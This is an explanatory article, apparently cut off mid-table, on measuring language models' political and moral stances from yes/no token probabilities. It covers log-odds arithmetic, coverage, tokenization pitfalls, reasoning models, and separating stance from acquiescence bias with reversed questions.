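# Measuring a language model's opinions from its yes/no probabilities

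## What a yes/no probability score is

A yes/no probability score measures how strongly a language model leans toward "yes" or "no" on a question. Researchers take it from the probabilities the model computes before it writes any text. They use these scores to study the political and moral positions that models express, and to test whether an intervention, such as a document in the prompt, a long conversation or further training, has changed those positions. The method borrows from opinion polling, where a pollster asks many people closed questions and counts the replies. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so a single question gives a graded result.

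### Tokens, probabilities and log-odds

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A short, common word such as "yes" is usually one token. Longer or rarer strings break into several: in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), Llama-family models split the label "SUPPORTS" into "S", "UPPORT" and "S". Given a text $x$, the model computes a raw score $s_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

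$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_v)}{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{V}} \exp(s_u)}$$

To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Computing a probability score doesn't require picking a token. *JET* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate answers, uses the formula unchanged, with the whole vocabulary in the denominator and no rescaling or trimming of the probabilities.

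Software usually reports the natural logarithm of each probability, the log probability or logprob. The difference between two logprobs is the log-odds:

$$\ln p(\text{yes}) - \ln p(\text{no}) = \ln \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}}$$

The last step holds because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. The score is zero when the two answers are equally probable, positive when "yes" is more probable and negative when "no" is. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) applied the same subtraction to 41 open-weight models reading short stories, comparing the word for where an object started ("box") with the word for where it ended up ("basket").

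In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks a model whether cities should ban private cars from their centres. The model gives probability 0.60 to "yes", 0.30 to "no" and 0.10 to other tokens. The logprobs of "yes" and "no" are −0.51 and −1.20, so the log-odds are 0.69, which means "yes" is twice as probable as "no". Between these two answers alone, the yes-probability is two thirds.

How much total probability a model gives the two answers depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, and text that contains a question can continue in many ways, for instance with a second question. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of replies guide the training. It tends to answer the question. *Language Statistics and False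 Belief Reasoning* therefore also tested its instruction-tuned models with a direct question, in addition to the sentence completion that suits a base model.

### Why researchers read probabilities

A researcher could instead ask the question many times and count the answers, which works but is slow and coarse. Suppose the researcher in the invented example adds a short text against the ban to the prompt, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.54 while that of "no" rises from 0.30 to 0.36. The log-odds drop from 0.69 to 0.41 and the yes-probability from 0.67 to 0.60. "Yes" is still the most probable answer, so recording only the top answer would miss the change.

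Sampling would eventually reveal the shift. With ten yes/no answers per condition, each estimate of the yes-probability has a standard error of about 0.15, more than twice the size of the shift. The researcher would need roughly 400 answers per condition before the difference reached two standard errors. Reading the probabilities takes one forward pass (one run of the network over the text) per condition and has no sampling error. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) similarly argues that, on factual questions, the accuracy of a model's output does not show how strongly the model prefers one alternative over another, or how that preference develops during training.

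Working from probabilities keeps the randomness of sampling out of a model's score, but the score still varies with the prompt. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in a model's political score into these two parts. One comes from the spread of the model's answer probabilities under a fixed prompt, and the other from changes in wording, language and answer format.

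A more practical obstacle is that many commercial services do not return logprobs. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) queried eighteen models through such services in 2025 and got logprobs for only six. For the others, they sampled ten answers per rating question instead.

### How the practice developed

The yes/no score developed directly from P(True), a score for factual answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and read the probability of each option. They wanted to learn whether a model can judge its own answers, and mainly studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters.

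In the same year, Perez and colleagues published sets of test questions written by language models, some of them on disputed matters. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) describes three sets, on language-processing research, philosophy and politics, in which imaginary users introduce themselves, give an opinion and ask for the model's view. These questions test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, more directly than they test the model's own leaning. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) score the philosophy set by subtracting the logprob of the answer that contradicts the user from the logprob of the answer that agrees. This is a log-odds score with "agree" in place of "yes".

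Some studies use survey questions that were written for people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question, they converted the logprobs of the answer letters to probabilities, rescaled these to add up to one, and compared the result with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They treated refusals separately. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys.

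Durmus and colleagues point out that models trained with RLHF generally spread probability less evenly over the options than base models do. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the instruction-tuned model they tested gave the economy 1.35%, while 41.2% of American respondents chose it. One of the feedback-tuned models in OpinionQA gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. This matters when reading the probabilities as strength of opinion, because an extreme score may be due as much to the training method as to the issue.

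More recent studies use several different readouts (rules that turn a model's output into a score). Samway and colleagues presented models with 1,152 scenarios in which a government restricts a human right, and read the probabilities of the ratings "1" to "5". Debevc and colleagues gave eight models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test and computed each position from the probabilities of all four answer options, where earlier studies had usually used a single answer. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares the same model before and after training. Each test item offers six replies, and the one with the highest average logprob per token counts as the model's choice. The score is the rise in the share of items on which that choice expresses the trained belief. This procedure generates no text, but it loses some of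 the advantage of using probabilities, because a reply that moves from fifth place to second does not change the score.

### Four things the score may measure

People who report such a score often call it the model's opinion. They could mean at least four different claims, which need different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model prefers one token to another after a particular prompt. In the invented example, "yes" is twice as probable as "no", which is true by definition. That preference may have nothing to do with cars, because a model can favour "yes" on almost any question, or favour whichever option comes first. Kelkar and colleagues report a 93% bias toward option A in Gemma 2 27B, and they showed every question in both orders to cancel it.

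A researcher may instead want to know the explicit answer, which is the position the model states in generated text when asked. The first token is a reasonable guide to that position, but the rest of the reply can qualify or withdraw it. Durmus and colleagues print a reply on sex between unmarried adults in which the model picks "Depends on the situation" and then adds that, as an AI system, it has no personal beliefs on such issues. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) reduces this problem by measuring probabilities later in the reply. The model first generates its answer up to the field where it has to name its stance, and the paper measures the probabilities of seven labels there, from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

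A stance is the side of a disputed question that a model favours, and how strongly, under stated conditions. It is stable if it survives changes that should not matter, such as new wording or a different order of options. Debevc and colleagues tested each model under 300 combinations of such changes and found that the phrasing of the instruction, the language and the answer format all moved its political position considerably. They also warn against reading too much into positions near the centre of the political compass, because in their design random guessing and always picking the first option both average out to the exact centre. A model near the centre may hold moderate positions or may barely be responding to the content of the questions.

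On the most ambitious reading, the score reveals a belief that guides behaviour. If the invented model favours the ban, this should show when a user asks it to draft a transport plan without mentioning a ban. There is some reason to doubt this reading. Shen and colleagues (2025), as cited by Samway and colleagues, compared three ways of probing a model's values, including token probabilities, and found only a weak correlation with the model's behaviour in situations where those values were at stake. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a related gap in a setting without opinions. They read option probabilities after each new piece of evidence. Larger models got better at inferring a user's type from past film ratings, but did not reliably use that inference to predict the user's rating of a particular film held back from the evidence.

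The field's terms do not clarify what a yes/no probability score is. Churina and colleagues define a "belief" as a difference in log-likelihood between two competing answers, which by itself is only a preference between two strings of tokens. They also test whether the preference carries over to other prompts, tasks and languages, and those tests give the word "belief" some content. Santurkar and colleagues use "LM opinions" for brevity, but they deny that the models have opinions of their own and see them as reflecting the people who took part in their design.

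### Reliability, validity and calibration

Psychologists and survey researchers have standard terms for the checks that separate these claims. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under conditions that should make no difference. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure, in this case a stance. Convergent validity means the score agrees with other measures of the same thing, such as the model's explicit answers. Discriminant validity means the score does not vary with things it should be distinct from, such as a general habit of answering "yes".

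A score can be reliable without being valid. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.60 on every question, its scores would be perfectly repeatable but would contain no information about its opinions on any topic. Durmus and colleagues concede that human surveys have limited construct validity when the respondent is a language model, because they were designed for people.

Calibration needs more care because the word already has a settled meaning in machine learning. Kadavath and colleagues call a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% probability are correct. Their RLHF models were badly calibrated, but dividing the raw scores by a single "temperature" of 2.5, which pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle, largely fixed this on three evaluations.

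The same correction would shrink the log-odds in the car example from 0.69 to 0.28 and the yes-probability from 0.67 to 0.57. Kadavath and colleagues could justify a temperature of 2.5 because their questions had right answers, so they could check which temperature best fitted the frequencies of right answers. Santurkar and colleagues note that survey questions in general have no right answer in that sense. The same is true of whether cities should ban cars, so there is no such frequency to help us choose between 0.57 and 0.67.

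An opinion score's scale has no meaning on its own, so researchers calibrate it against explicit instructions and explicit answers. In known-stance prompts, the researcher tells the model to support the ban, then to oppose it, and records the score each time. The researcher also asks the model directly what it thinks and compares the reply with the score. The researcher can then place a log-odds value of 0.69 between the scores the model gets when told to support the ban and when told to oppose it.

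## Building the score: question, answer tokens and arithmetic

A yes/no score depends on the wording of the question, the layout of the prompt and the list of tokens that count as "yes". To compare scores across conditions, a researcher therefore chooses these before the first measurement and keeps them the same throughout.

### The question and the prompt

A good item covers a single proposition, such as "Should cities ban private cars from their centres?" If the question added "and spend the money on trams", neither "yes" nor "no" would express support for the ban alone. Researchers usually also write a reversed wording of each item, so that a general tendency to answer "yes" cancels out.

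An instruction about the form of the answer, such as "Answer with only yes or no," follows the question. In the BayesBench experiments, Samanta and colleagues list the allowed letters in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and for film ratings they repeat the list at the end of every question. They prefer letter labels to open answers because there are many ways to phrase the same outcome in an open answer.

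The researcher then places the question in the model's chat template, a fixed layout of special tokens that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Each model family has its own template, and the prompt should stop exactly where the assistant's reply begins. If it stops too early, the model may continue the user's message and assign little probability to either answer.

The system prompt also affects the measurement. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* gave ten models a questionnaire about the self before training them on any belief. In six of them, the belief the model chose most often changed with the system prompt.

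Dividing the same text into messages differently can also change a model's probabilities. Samanta and colleagues showed Qwen 2.5 3B a hundred coin flips and compared its probability of heads with the mathematically correct estimate. The average error was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten per message, and 18.2 with all hundred in one message. A researcher who compares a long conversation with a single document should therefore expect some difference from the layout alone.

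### The position to read

Most yes/no scores come from the first token of the reply. With a chat template, the most likely forms of that token are usually "Yes" and "No" without a leading space. A plain prompt for a base model often ends in "Answer:", which makes the forms with a leading space more likely. This is because most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. If such a prompt ends with a stray space, the forms with a leading space no longer fit well, and the probability spreads over rarer tokens.

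If a model tends to open with a preamble, the score has to use the probabilities at a later token. *Confident but Conflicted* asks for a reply in JSON, a structured text format with named fields. The stance field comes first, before the field for reasons, so the model has not yet argued for either side when it states its stance. The software finds the first generated token that begins a stance label and reads the distribution at that point.

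Alternatively, the researcher can write the opening of the reply, for example "My answer is", and read the probabilities for the next token. This puts a larger share of the probability on the two answers, but the model might not have produced that opening itself, and studies that use different openings measure slightly different things.

### Adding the answer tokens

"Yes", "yes" and the same words with a leading space are separate tokens with separate probabilities, and all of them mean yes. Suppose that in the invented example, with the text against the car ban in the prompt, the model gives these probabilities:

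| Token | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Yes" | 0.400 | −0.92 |
| "yes" | 0.110 | −2.21 |
| " Yes" | 0.020 | −3.91 |
| " yes" | 0.010 | −4.61 |
| "No" | 0.330 | −1.11 |
| "no" | 0.020 | −3.91 |
| " No" | 0.007 | −4.96 |
| " no" | 0.003 | −5.81 |
| All other tokens | 0.100 | |

Let $Y$ be the set of yes tokens and $\ell_v$ the logprob of token $v$. The total probability of yes, $P_Y$, is the sum of the individual probabilities. Software that starts from logprobs computes it with a formula known as log-sum-exp:

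$$\ln P_Y = m + \ln \sum_{v \in Y} \exp(\ell_v - m), \qquad m = \max_{v \in Y} \ell_v$$

Subtracting the largest logprob $m$ first, and adding it back at the end, prevents the computer from rounding very small probabilities to zero. The same formula gives $P_N$ for the no tokens. Three quantities follow:

$$\text{coverage} = P_Y + P_N, \qquad \text{yes-probability} = \frac{P_Y}{P_Y + P_N}, \qquad \text{log-odds} = \ln P_Y - \ln P_N$$

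In the example $P_Y$ is 0.54 and $P_N$ is 0.36. Coverage is 0.90, the yes-probability is 0.60 and the log-odds are 0.41.

Shortcuts give different results. Using only the most common form on each side, "Yes" and "No" without a leading space, would give log-odds of 0.19, less than half the proper value, because this model puts a larger share of its yes probability than of its no probability into the other forms. Averaging the four logprobs on each side would give 1.04. Averaging logprobs corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so a rare variant such as " no" lowers the average as much as a common one raises it.

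### What coverage adds

The yes-probability and the log-odds can each be computed from the other, and neither depends on coverage. If the model gave yes a probability of 0.0054 and no 0.0036, the yes-probability would still be 0.60 and the log-odds still 0.41, even though 99.1% of the probability would be on other tokens.

A simple bound shows how much coverage matters. Suppose every reply that opens with a token other than yes or no eventually arrives at one of them. The model's overall probability of answering yes then lies between $P_Y$, if all those replies end in no, and $1 - P_N$, if they all end in yes. With a coverage of 0.90, a reading of 0.60 is informative because it places this probability between 0.54 and 0.64. With a coverage of 0.009, the same reading gives a range of 0.005 to 0.996, so we learn almost nothing from it about how the model would answer.

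Samanta and colleagues add up the probabilities of each letter's variants in the same way. If the total for all the letters is below 0.01, their program returns 0.5 for a two-way question and records a warning. This cut-off catches only near-total failures, since a total of 0.02 passes. It is safer to treat the item as missing than to return 0.5, which looks like a balanced answer and pulls an average toward the middle.

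Coverage should be reported separately for each condition, since the intervention may change it. Churina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on false statements and then questioned them in several formats. Before training, one model correctly answered that hockey players hit a puck, but afterward it answered "ball". When asked for yes/no or JSON answers, it often produced verbose or malformed text instead. A first-token score from such a model could change because the training damaged its ability to follow the answer instruction. Coverage also falls when a model declines to answer, and dividing by coverage hides the refusal.

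### When the tokens do not match the answers

A model can express agreement without using any token on the list, for example by beginning with "Absolutely", "Definitely" or "Yeah". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem for multiple-choice questions. Wordings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability although they refer to the same thing, so a correct option can lose because its probability is split between them.

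An incomplete token list is mostly a risk when comparing opinion scores across conditions. Suppose an intervention makes the invented model more emphatic and moves 0.20 of probability from "Yes" to "Absolutely", which is not on the list. The total probability of the listed yes tokens falls from 0.54 to 0.34 while no stays at 0.36, so the log-odds drop from 0.41 to −0.06. The score now leans toward no, although the model agrees as often as before. A drop in coverage, here from 0.90 to 0.70, is the warning sign, and printing the ten most probable tokens in each condition usually reveals the cause. If the researcher then extends the list, every condition has to be rescored with the longer list.

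**Shared first tokens** cause an error that coverage does not reveal. If a survey offers "Yes", "No" and "No opinion", the probability of the first token "No" includes both of the last two, and the score leans too far toward no. In *Confident but Conflicted*, "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" both begin with the token "Strongly". The paper separates them by multiplying in the probability of the second word:

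$$p(\text{Strongly Agree}) = p(\text{Strongly}) \times p(\text{Agree} \mid \text{Strongly})$$

The second factor is correct only if "Strongly" is already in the text when the model computes it. If the model generated a different label, computing the second factor takes another forward pass with "Strongly" inserted.

The scale in that study has another such pair, "Somewhat Agree" and "Somewhat Disagree", which the described procedure does not separate. This may have affected the paper's entropy values, which measure the spread of each answer distribution from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (an even spread over all seven labels). The paper reports a floor of about 0.35 and attributes it to small amounts of probability left on the other labels. An even split between two of the seven labels gives $1/\log_2 7$, or about 0.356, so counting a single probability for two labels would also produce a floor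 near the reported value. The paper's description is not enough to confirm that this happened.

**Truncated lists** are a problem with commercial services, which return only the most probable tokens at each position. OpenAI's interface returned at most 20 in 2025. If every form of "no" is missing from the list, its probability is unknown but not zero. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.97 and the last token on the list has 0.001. Each of the four missing forms of "no" can then have at most 0.001, so $P_N$ is at most 0.004 and the log-odds are at least 5.5, which the researcher can report as a lower bound. Treating the missing tokens as zero would make the log-odds infinite, and filling in an arbitrary small number would make the size of any shift depend on that number. Truncation mostly affects lopsided answers and exaggerates the winning side's lead.

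**Preambles** lower coverage and can also bias the ratio, because hedged replies may not split evenly between the two answers. Suppose a model begins 10% of its replies with "Yes", 10% with "No", and 80% with "It" (as in "It depends"). If three quarters of the hedged replies end up opposing the ban, then 70% of all replies oppose it, but the first-token score is exactly balanced. High coverage does not completely rule out this kind of error, since a reply that begins with "No" may turn out to be "No doubt about it, they should."

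### Scoring whole answers

A researcher can avoid choosing a single token by scoring complete answers. The probability of an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\ln p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Churina and colleagues use this sum for their measure of factual belief. They compute it for a correct answer $y^+$ and a plausible false one $y^-$ and take the difference:

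$$\Delta LL = \ln p(y^+ \mid x) - \ln p(y^- \mid x)$$

For the question about the capital of France, the correct answer is Paris and the false one is Marseille. The program feeds the question and the answer through the model together but adds up only the logprobs of the answer tokens. A positive score counts as a preference for the correct answer, and a negative score counts as a preference for the false one.

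The sum can distinguish answers that begin with the same tokens. For example, the two answers compared for the end of the First World War are 1918 and 1922. A tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits gives both the same first two tokens, so comparing only their first tokens could not distinguish them. Churina and colleagues, however, use only the first token in their layer-by-layer analysis, and report that it agreed with the full sum on the few answers that had more than one token.

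However, the difference between two answers' scores does not show how likely the model is to give either answer. It always favours one side, even if the model would produce neither. In the same study, roughly 25% to 35% of the generated replies matched neither answer or expressed no clear preference, but $\Delta LL$ still sorted every item into correct or false. For a yes/no question, the researcher can at least report the total probability of all the scored answers.

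#### The effect of length

Each token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so summing the tokens' log-probabilities favours short answers. The formula used by Churina and colleagues does not correct for length, although they write that their sum makes answers of different lengths comparable. Their comparison is reasonable mainly because most of the answers are a single short word or number.

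Many researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives the average logprob per token. This changes the bias without removing it. Take a two-token answer in which each token has probability 0.5 and an eight-token answer in which each has 0.8:

| | Sum of logprobs | Average per token |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two tokens at 0.5 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| Eight tokens at 0.8 | −1.79 | −0.22 |

Summing the token log-probabilities favours the shorter answer, but averaging them favours the longer one because it helps long replies with predictable endings, such as stock phrases whose last words are easy to guess. The average is also not the logarithm of a probability that the model assigns to the reply, so the difference between two averages is not a log-odds.

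The best remedy is to write answers of similar length. When two answers have exactly the same number of tokens, the sum and the average always rank them the same way. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* uses the per-token average but also keeps the six replies to each item similar in length, typically varying by about a fifth of the mean.

#### Replies that are likely everywhere

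Some replies score well because their wording is common in general. Holtzman and colleagues proposed subtracting the score that the same answer gets after a short neutral prompt $x_0$:

$$\text{score}(y) = \ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid x_0)$$

The study of first-person reactions tried a correction of this kind, with "Say something." as the neutral prompt. Before the correction, training Llama-3.1-8B on a belief raised the share of items on which it chose that belief by more than 20 percentage points. After the subtraction, the rise was 6.1 points and no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the training effect was therefore that the model became more likely to give certain replies, whatever the situation.

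Whether to subtract such a rise depends on the question. A person who feels incapable in every situation holds that belief especially strongly, so subtracting the rise may discard part of what the study was meant to measure. The case for subtracting is stronger for the car ban. If an intervention also makes "yes" more likely after a neutral prompt, at least some of the change is unrelated to cars.

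The choice of readout can also decide a result. In the same study, two trained models answered established questionnaires on self-esteem, loneliness and self-efficacy. When the researchers read the probability of each rating, the questionnaire that matched the trained belief changed most for one of the three pairs of opposite beliefs in Qwen3-8B and for none in Llama-3.1-8B. With a likelihood-based readout that they added later, the matching questionnaire changed most for two of the three pairs in both models. A researcher who tries several readouts should report all of them, because picking the one with the clearest result afterwards can make a chance result look like a finding.

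### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often several hundred words long, before it answers. The chain usually reaches a conclusion, so the answer token then has a probability close to 0 or 1. That probability is a poor measure of how strongly the model leans, because if the model answered the same question again, it might write a different chain and reach the opposite answer with the same near-certainty.

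The model's overall probability of yes is an average over all the chains $r$ it could write, weighted by how likely each one is. A researcher estimates it by sampling $n$ of them:

$$p(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{yes} \mid x, r) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{yes} \mid x, r_i)$$

The average across chains has to be over probabilities, not log-odds. Suppose three of five chains end with a yes-probability of 0.999 and two with 0.001. The mean probability is 0.60, or log-odds of 0.41. Averaging the five log-odds instead gives 1.38, or a yes-probability of 0.80. If the chains were more certain, at 0.9999 and 0.0001, the average log-odds would rise to 1.84, even though still only three of the five favored yes.

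Since each chain contributes a value close to 0 or 1, reading probabilities after the chain is hardly more precise than counting the written answers. The familiar formula for the standard error of a proportion applies, $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, where $q$ is the true yes-share. For a yes-share of 0.60:

| Chains sampled | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Standard error in log-odds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
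| 20 | 0.11 | 0.39 to 0.81 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.14 |

With 20 chains, a researcher cannot tell which side the model favours. Even with 200 per condition, the shift from 0.67 to 0.60 in the invented example is only about 1.4 standard errors. Small samples can also make the estimated log-odds infinite when the model nearly always gives the same answer. For example, a model that answers yes 95% of the time will produce all yeses in more than a third of samples of 20. These figures describe the error for one question, and a study of many questions also needs error bars over the questions.

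Sampling settings affect the score when the researcher calculates it by counting sampled answers. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the differences between logprobs, so a model with two one-token answers and a yes-probability of 0.60 would answer yes about 69% of the time. Many studies also use a "top-p" cut-off, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a set total probability. With a cut-off of 0.9, an answer with a probability of 0.05 may never appear. To estimate the model's own probabilities, the researcher needs a temperature of 1 and no cut-off.

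Switching the reasoning off, if the model allows it, takes less compute. *Confident but Conflicted* disabled the "thinking" mode of Qwen3.5-9B because it studied the model's immediate response to conflicting evidence. The result applies to the model in that mode, so if people use the model with reasoning on, the researcher still has to check that its answers lean the same way.

### Access to logprobs and their stability

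A researcher can compute the probability of every token with an open-weight model, but many providers of closed models return no token probabilities. *Confident but Conflicted* therefore analyzed probabilities only for two open-weight models and used just the written answers of Grok-3 and GPT-4o. Providers can change what they return, so a study should record the exact model version, the date and the number of tokens for which the provider returned probabilities. If a model returns no probabilities, the only option is to count sampled answers, which is subject to the errors given above.

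Logprobs from a hosted service also usually vary between identical requests, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (ICLR 2026) found. The likely reason is that a computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The paper averages repeated readings of a single token's logprob to detect when a provider has changed the model, even by one step of additional training.

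The researcher should send the same request several times, report the spread, and treat any shift smaller than that spread as unmeasured. The researcher should also alternate requests from the different conditions, because if all the baseline readings came on Monday and all the others on Thursday, an unannounced model update in between would look like an effect of the intervention.

Local models give steadier results, but not exact ones. Many programs store numbers in bfloat16, a compact format with about two to three significant digits. In this format, raw scores between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart, so a log-odds of 0.41 becomes 0.375 or 0.5. Computing the final scores in 32-bit precision avoids this rounding, but converting them to 32-bit afterwards can't recover the lost digits.

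Some studies have measured how much such technical choices matter. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* found that compressing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to four bits changed the average effect of belief training by −1.1 percentage points (90% interval −2.8 to 0.6). *Confident but Conflicted* ran Llama-3.3-70B in two programs and compared its most frequent stance under 50 conditions. The most frequent stance was the same in 47 conditions and differed by one step on the seven-point scale in the other three. This is reassuring for sampled answers, but the test is coarse and could miss differences of a few tenths in log-odds.

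### Measuring during a conversation

Researchers often want to follow a model's stance as a conversation develops. Asking for it after every turn would interfere, because the model's earlier answers would remain in the conversation and could make later answers more consistent with them. Samanta and colleagues avoid this with a read-only probe. In one experiment, a simulated user describes a real dispute from a Reddit forum piece by piece and wonders who was in the wrong. After each piece, the program appends a two-option question about whether the user was at fault, reads the probabilities of "A" and "B", and deletes the question. It does this once for each order of the options before the conversation continues.

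The probe also records coverage, the total probability on the two letters. Coverage is useful because the study compares two kinds of conversation. In one, the system prompt tells the model to reply with only A or B. In the other, it asks for a natural, conversational tone, so the sudden request for a letter fits less well. A difference in score between the two is easier to interpret if coverage was high in both.

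The probe in BayesBench's film-rating experiment changes the conversation. The program takes the model's most probable answer about the user's type and inserts it as the model's own reply. Later readings may therefore depend on earlier ones, and a mistaken early guess could persist because it stays in the conversation.

Deleting the question keeps it from affecting later turns, but it can still affect the reading itself. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, examined this effect. They held 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models and asked after every turn how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the model was, on a scale from 0 to 9. They computed the rating from the probabilities of the ten digits and left the question out of later turns. They also measured the same four states from the model's internal activations, along directions that separate, for instance, happy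 from sad replies.

The question shifted these internal measurements by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued without it. The measurements had a median correlation of 0.50 between consecutive ordinary turns, but only 0.12 between a turn that answered the rating question and the next ordinary turn. A question about the length of the previous reply, which doesn't mention feelings, shifted them just as much. Where a rating tracked the internal measurement, the state after the question explained an average of 13.6% of the rating's variation, and the state before it only 2.0%.

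These results concern simulated moods in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and opinions about cars may be less fragile. But the results still limit what a read-only probe can establish. If the log-odds for the car ban fall from one turn to the next, the conversation has changed how the model would answer at that point, but the score does not show that the model was leaning either way before the question was asked.

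## Separating opinion from habits of answering

A yes-probability of 0.60 for the car ban could mean that the model mildly supports the ban, but other explanations fit equally well. The model could have no leaning on cars and favour "yes" on every question, or it could strongly support the ban but tend to favour "no". Survey researchers also find the habit of favouring "yes" in people, and call it acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its size.

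A single yes/no question cannot separate a model's opinion from its habits of answering. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Should cities ban private cars from their centres? Answer with only yes or no." That answer accepts the proposal, uses the word "yes", and picks the option listed first. A tendency to do any of these can raise the probability of "yes". Repeating the same question does not help, because "yes" still does all three.

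### Asking the question both ways

The standard way to separate an opinion from a tendency to answer "yes" is to ask both a question and its reverse, such as "Should cities ban private cars from their centres?" and "Should cities allow private cars in their centres?" A supporter of the ban should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, while a model that is merely biased towards "yes" will answer "yes" to both.

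Take support for the ban as the positive side of the issue. Let $p_+$ be the probability of that side when "yes" expresses it, and $p_-$ its probability when "no" expresses it. A stance in favour of the ban raises both. A pull toward "yes" raises $p_+$ and lowers $p_-$. If $z$ stands for the stance and $b$ for the pull, the simplest description is:

$$p_+ = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{2} + \tfrac{b}{2}, \qquad p_- = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{2} - \tfrac{b}{2}$$

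Adding the two equations removes $b$, and subtracting one from the other removes $z$:

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses these formulas for every comparison of yes/no answers. The stance estimate $z$ runs from −1 (always against the ban) to +1 (always for it). The response bias $b$ is positive when it favors "yes" and negative when it favors "no".

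In the invented example, the model answers "yes" to "Ban cars?" with probability 0.60, as in the token table above. Suppose it answers "yes" to "Allow cars?" with probability 0.20, and so "no" with probability 0.80. Then $p_+$ is 0.60, $p_-$ is 0.80, $z$ is +0.40 and $b$ is −0.20. The first question alone would have given a stance of $2 \times 0.60 - 1 = +0.20$, half the paired estimate, because the model's tendency to answer "no" lowered it. The second question alone would have given +0.60.

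Measuring response bias means comparing the probability the model gives the same side in both questions. Subtracting one yes-probability from the other ($0.60 - 0.20$) instead gives the model's stance, +0.40. Huang warns that grouping the answers by word in this way would count the stance as a response bias.

Because $p_+$ and $p_-$ lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of $z$ and $b$ cannot add up to more than 1. If $b$ is −0.90, $z$ must lie between −0.10 and +0.10, however strongly the model leans on the issue. A small $z$ next to a large $b$ is therefore not evidence of a balanced stance.

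Log-odds avoid this squeeze if the habit adds a constant amount to the log-odds of "yes". In the example, the log-odds of the pro-ban side are 0.41 in the first question and 1.39 in the second. Half their sum, 0.90, measures the stance, and half their difference, −0.49, measures the habit, here a pull toward "no". If that pull strengthened to −3, the stance in log-odds would stay at 0.90, but $z$ would fall from 0.40 to 0.09. With small samples of answers, estimated log-odds are often infinite, so $z$ and $b$ are more practical.

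### Do models favour "yes" or "no"?

Braun looked for acquiescence in five models by rewording two-choice questions about legal texts. The neutral version might ask what kind of clause a contract contains and offer "Valid" or "Void". Other versions might ask "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The nine tasks covered English, German and Polish. All results come from single answers sampled at temperature 1.

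In English, switching from the neutral question to the plain yes/no question increased answers for the second side ("Void", now expressed by "no") by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. When the question used "disagree", "no" expressed the first side instead, but four of the five models still gave more "no" answers than they had given second-side answers to the neutral question. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" in English regardless of what it means. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

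His published counts do not bear out the conclusion for "disagree". There, "no" means that the clause is valid, so the right baseline is the number of first-side answers to the neutral question. Llama-3.1-8B gave 2,915 of these out of 3,394 but answered "no" to the "disagree" version only 1,390 times. The reversed-pair formulas, applied to the "agree" and "disagree" counts, give the following biases:

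| Model | $b$ from Braun's English counts |
|---|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.30 |
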